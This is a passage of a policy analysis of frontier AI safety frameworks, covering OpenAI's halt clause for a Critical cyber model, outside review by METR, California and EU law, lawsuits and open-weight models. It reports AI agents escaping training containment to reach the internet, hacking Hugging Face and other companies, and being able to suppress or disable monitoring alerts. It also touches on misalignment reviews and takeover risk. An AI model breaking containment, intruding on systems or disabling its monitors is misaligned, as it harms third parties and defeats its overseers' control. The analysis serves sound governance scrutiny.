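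The case against OpenAI starts from the clause's wording, which makes no exception for development under better security, yet some Astra training continued throughout. If the controls of 7 August were the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it within a day of concluding that it might need one. If the standard was instead the fuller requirements of 18 August, development had continued for eleven days without it. Neither announcement calls its list a Critical standard. The framework refers to an appendix for the High standard but to nothing comparable for Critical.

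OpenAI's framework was also out of date, since the company had expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. It could have done so in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, which described the April 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the April 2025 framework. Two weeks later, when it declared Astra Critical, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. It released Astra two days after that.

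OpenAI did not publish a revised framework or a separate Critical standard with the release. The safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews it described in November would fit well in such a standard, but a blog post about current practice does not replace one. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, argued in August that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency measures permanent.

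OpenAI missed its own forecast but broke no commitment, since it had stated only an expectation. It restarted its largest run on 28 August because it had met its new requirements, but the delay left outsiders with no published standard for judging whether those requirements were strict enough for a Critical model.

OpenAI followed the purpose of the clause better than its wording. It slowed down, spent heavily on security and delayed a valuable product, which a company ignoring its framework would not have done. But I find it hard to read "halt further development" as permission to continue any work that meets the new controls. If OpenAI believes continuing under those controls is safer, it should write that into the framework.

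Some evidence also suggests that the new controls were too weak when the large run resumed. OpenAI had designed them so that a single compromised system could not give a model internet access. Yet in the September incident that Business Today reported, a model in training got online through a single misconfiguration. Containment had failed again, although this time the monitors detected it.

Outside observers mostly welcomed the pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety bar. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Market pressure was considerable because both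 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

Anthropic took a different position on 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement. It said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This is consistent with the idea behind safety frameworks, that a developer whose safeguards are ready has no reason to stop. But Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems that summer, which makes it harder to accept that its safeguards were ready.

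### Google's Gemini models

Google's alert threshold has given it a long lead time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for hacking in the first half of 2025, but by November no Gemini model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Google had not had to produce the safety case required at that level.

Google has since released stronger models, and the November 2025 result does not apply to them. If a later model solved even a few of the end-to-end challenges that Gemini 3 Pro failed, Google might, like OpenAI in February 2026, be unable to show that its model was still below the threshold.

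In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express. This happened during testing, as in the other developers' cases. A cyber CCL rating would not by itself have required any protection against such hacking at that stage.

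## Who can hold developers to their thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI decided for itself that a partial pause satisfied the halt clause in its framework. Anyone who disagreed could only look for help from OpenAI's board, outside reviewers, the law or rival companies. All of these have some influence over a developer, but few can stop a release.

### Inside the company

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and picks its chair. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The framework also bars the group from blocking a launch by withholding its view (a "filibuster"). The chief executive therefore decides how much weight to give the group's advice, and a member who keeps recommending delay may not get a second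 term.

The board has more power on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release, so the committee has to notice a problem and act before the launch. Astra's general release came two days after its Critical rating, although the committee could have followed the case since early August.

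At least one member of that committee, Paul Christiano, has strong reasons to use its powers. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that developers should probably slow down now, and that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% risk of an AI takeover. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, was speaking for himself and not for the board.

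Leadership also controls the wording of the thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but does not call for public notice or a board vote before a change. Leadership could therefore raise a threshold while a model was approaching it, unless the board intervened.

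Outsiders have even less say over ratings. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought in July that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical and released both. A Critical rating therefore no longer rules out an ordinary launch, as long as the company judges its own safeguards to be good enough.

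It also matters who prepares these judgements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, which had also said that senior staff in existing teams were taking over the different subjects. The two sides seem to agree on much of the new arrangement but disagree about whether a team still exists.

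The arrangement could work well if Jain has the time and authority to combine the separate assessments. But each specialist could find their own risk acceptable while nobody examines the risks together, such as when a model is good at both hacking and hiding its reasoning from monitors. OpenAI's framework assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name, so disbanding the team would not have violated the framework.

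OpenAI's framework makes clear who is responsible, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, points out that Google's framework does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### What outside reviewers can see and do

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show the value and limits of outside review. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently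 ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see more.

But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, a veto makes favourable reviews hard to interpret, because unfavourable ones may never be published.

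Anthropic loosened these terms in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish.

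Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, in a project that began before the October terms. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. A review of cyber safeguards would face the same problem, since a full account of how a monitor works would help people evade it.

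METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk in the equivalent section of the February report. METR could publish its disagreements, but it could not change a rating or delay a model.

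None of these reviews tested a cyber threshold, because Anthropic doesn't have one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic, but the pilot covered misalignment risks from agents working inside the companies, not criminals using released models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* noted in October that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedding evaluators.

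Access to a developer's internal systems can reveal failures that no test of a released model would find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months its biological weapons classifiers had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations. Anthropic reported this lapse itself, but a company that wanted to hide one could probably have done so unless someone independent was checking which systems the filters covered.

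Who reviews a developer also matters, because developers choose their own reviewers. METR takes no money from AI companies. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as critics of financial auditing have long complained. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

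Even a well-funded, independent reviewer needs a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. For example, OpenAI's standard for Astra's safeguards is that they "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran the tests it described, but would have to invent a pass mark to decide whether the safeguards met that standard.

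Government institutes add expertise and sometimes access to secret intelligence, but they do not necessarily have authority over developers. Britain's AISI, a research body rather than a regulator, tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to delay a release. OpenAI released Astra even though AISI had run out of time to finish testing it. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but that pledge alone does not give the auditors or evaluators a veto.

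### What the law requires

California and the European Union have turned parts of the safety-framework idea into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following a voluntary code of practice that describes how to do this.

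| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code write a framework, follow it and report to the Commission on each model |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
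| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over a model | No express power to block a release | Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market |

Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but their frameworks must explain how they set those thresholds, decide whether a model has reached them, and apply safeguards. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, since a company can pick its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it is honest and follows the plan in force.

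California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower on hacking than most developers' thresholds. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, it refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that makes a team of professional hackers eight times faster could be extremely dangerous without clearly fitting that description.

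The EU has much stronger penalties. For a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum fine. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. Its enforcement powers took effect after the Hugging Face break-in in July and only five days before OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not by itself stop a company from developing it in California or selling it elsewhere.

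### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required at the High level. It argued that the California law made this requirement binding.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card.

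The wording favours the Midas Project. The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the danger, but the adjacent list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's framework accepts a model's inability to act alone as one argument that the misalignment risk is low enough. OpenAI would have had a better defence if it had agreed that the requirement applied and used this argument in a safeguards report to show that GPT-5.3-Codex met it. Instead, it explained in the model's system card why the requirement did not apply. Even if OpenAI had always understood the rule this way, clarifying it on launch day looks like making an exception for the product.

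The complaint has had no clear outcome. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Johnston raised the matter again in July, after OpenAI's agents had reportedly worked for days to attack Hugging Face. Johnston asked where the safeguards were, given that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Nolan's account of this mentions no ruling or penalty.

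### Whether OpenAI's stricter promises are binding

In May 2026, OpenAI made this kind of complaint harder to bring with its new Frontier Governance Framework, which states that it is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the longer safety document OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
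|---|---|---|
| Legal role | OpenAI's own policy, which it says can go beyond the law | Official framework under SB 53; public summary for the EU |
| Models inside the company | Major internal agents; any model at the Critical level during development | Some internal uses, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No halt clause; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
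| Changes | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Legal department oversees; OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee and publishes them within 30 days |

SB 53's duty to obey a published framework most clearly applies to the document OpenAI has named for that purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework. On this reading, California could fine OpenAI for breaking that framework, but not for ignoring the halt clause, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The newer Frontier Governance Framework also omits the specific promise behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, so the same complaint would be weaker today.

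A court might read the documents differently. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. A lawyer for the state could argue that this makes at least the appendix part of OpenAI's official framework. That argument would be harder to make for the halt clause, because OpenAI explicitly reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may exceed its legal duties.

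There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because companies would make fewer ambitious promises if they could be fined for breaking any of them, and OpenAI might delete the halt clause. But the strictest rules, which matter most for a Critical model, will be the hardest for a regulator to enforce. In a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Google DeepMind seems to have kept a single framework, and the GovAI analysis is tentatively positive about that.

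### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

A government can also enforce a voluntary promise indirectly, by arguing that the company deceived the public in making it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses the company of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices.

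According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one alleged case from June, OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

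OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, but this is a weak defence if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance (harm to a right that many people share). Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI's official framework contained a particular promise. The competition law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so the state can rely on misleading statements wherever OpenAI made them. The state can also use that law to sue over violations of other statutes, possibly including SB 53.

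The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it found that both had misled a million customers, and counted each customer as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $5 billion.

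The court order California wants could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models before release, which rules about release do not cover. But the case could take years, and Astra went from a possible Critical rating to general release in 27 days. A lawsuit is therefore much more useful for changing a company's later conduct than for stopping a particular model.

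The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is taking a similar approach. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations by both companies and sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act without a new AI law or a cyber threshold.

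These cases could make frameworks more honest, but also vaguer. Prosecutors can compare a company's conduct much more easily with a promise to halt development at a defined level than with a promise to "take appropriate steps." SB 53 limits this problem slightly by requiring every large developer to publish something about its thresholds, but it doesn't require the thresholds to be precise.

Federal law could also replace some of the state rules. Calvin criticised Anthropic for sharing a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. thezvi found the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, thezvi did not find it clearly better than passing nothing.

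### Rivals and open-weight models

A threshold binds only the company that wrote it. If OpenAI restricts a model, criminals can wait for another developer to release a similar one, and marginal-risk clauses may then let OpenAI relax its safeguards. Competitors can also push a company toward caution by embarrassing it into agreeing to a safety measure, but they cannot make it follow through. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the idea, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-October, Anthropic had evaluators in its offices, but OpenAI had not yet published a plan.

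Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long one developer's safeguards can help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated the gap in October. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking, in February. With a gap of six to seven months, open-weight models would have caught up with it in August or September, and would match the version of Astra released in September by March or April 2027.

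If the length of hacking tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then the best closed models, which are six to seven months ahead of the best open ones, can handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. During that time, defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws that attackers with open models would probably miss. Once a comparable open model appears, though, its developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies.

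The developer of an open-weight model can still make it less dangerous before release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company published the weights in November, a few weeks after Epoch AI made its estimate.

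Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on that test, lowering its score from 90.5% to 81%. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. An attacker may also be able to make up for the lost skill by making repeated attempts or training the model on the missing material. Moonshot's decision shows that an open-weight developer may choose to limit misuse, but this method doesn't achieve much by itself.

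Governments could put some controls on the companies that host open-weight models. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from these companies, which could monitor for abuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosting services, developers and users to secure the systems they control. Controls on hosts would help against ordinary criminals, but a state-backed group could buy its own hardware.

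OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. How long it lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up, which no single company's framework can control. A window of six or seven months may be long enough for a large software company to find and fix the worst flaws in its products, but probably not for a hospital that needs a year to replace its old servers.
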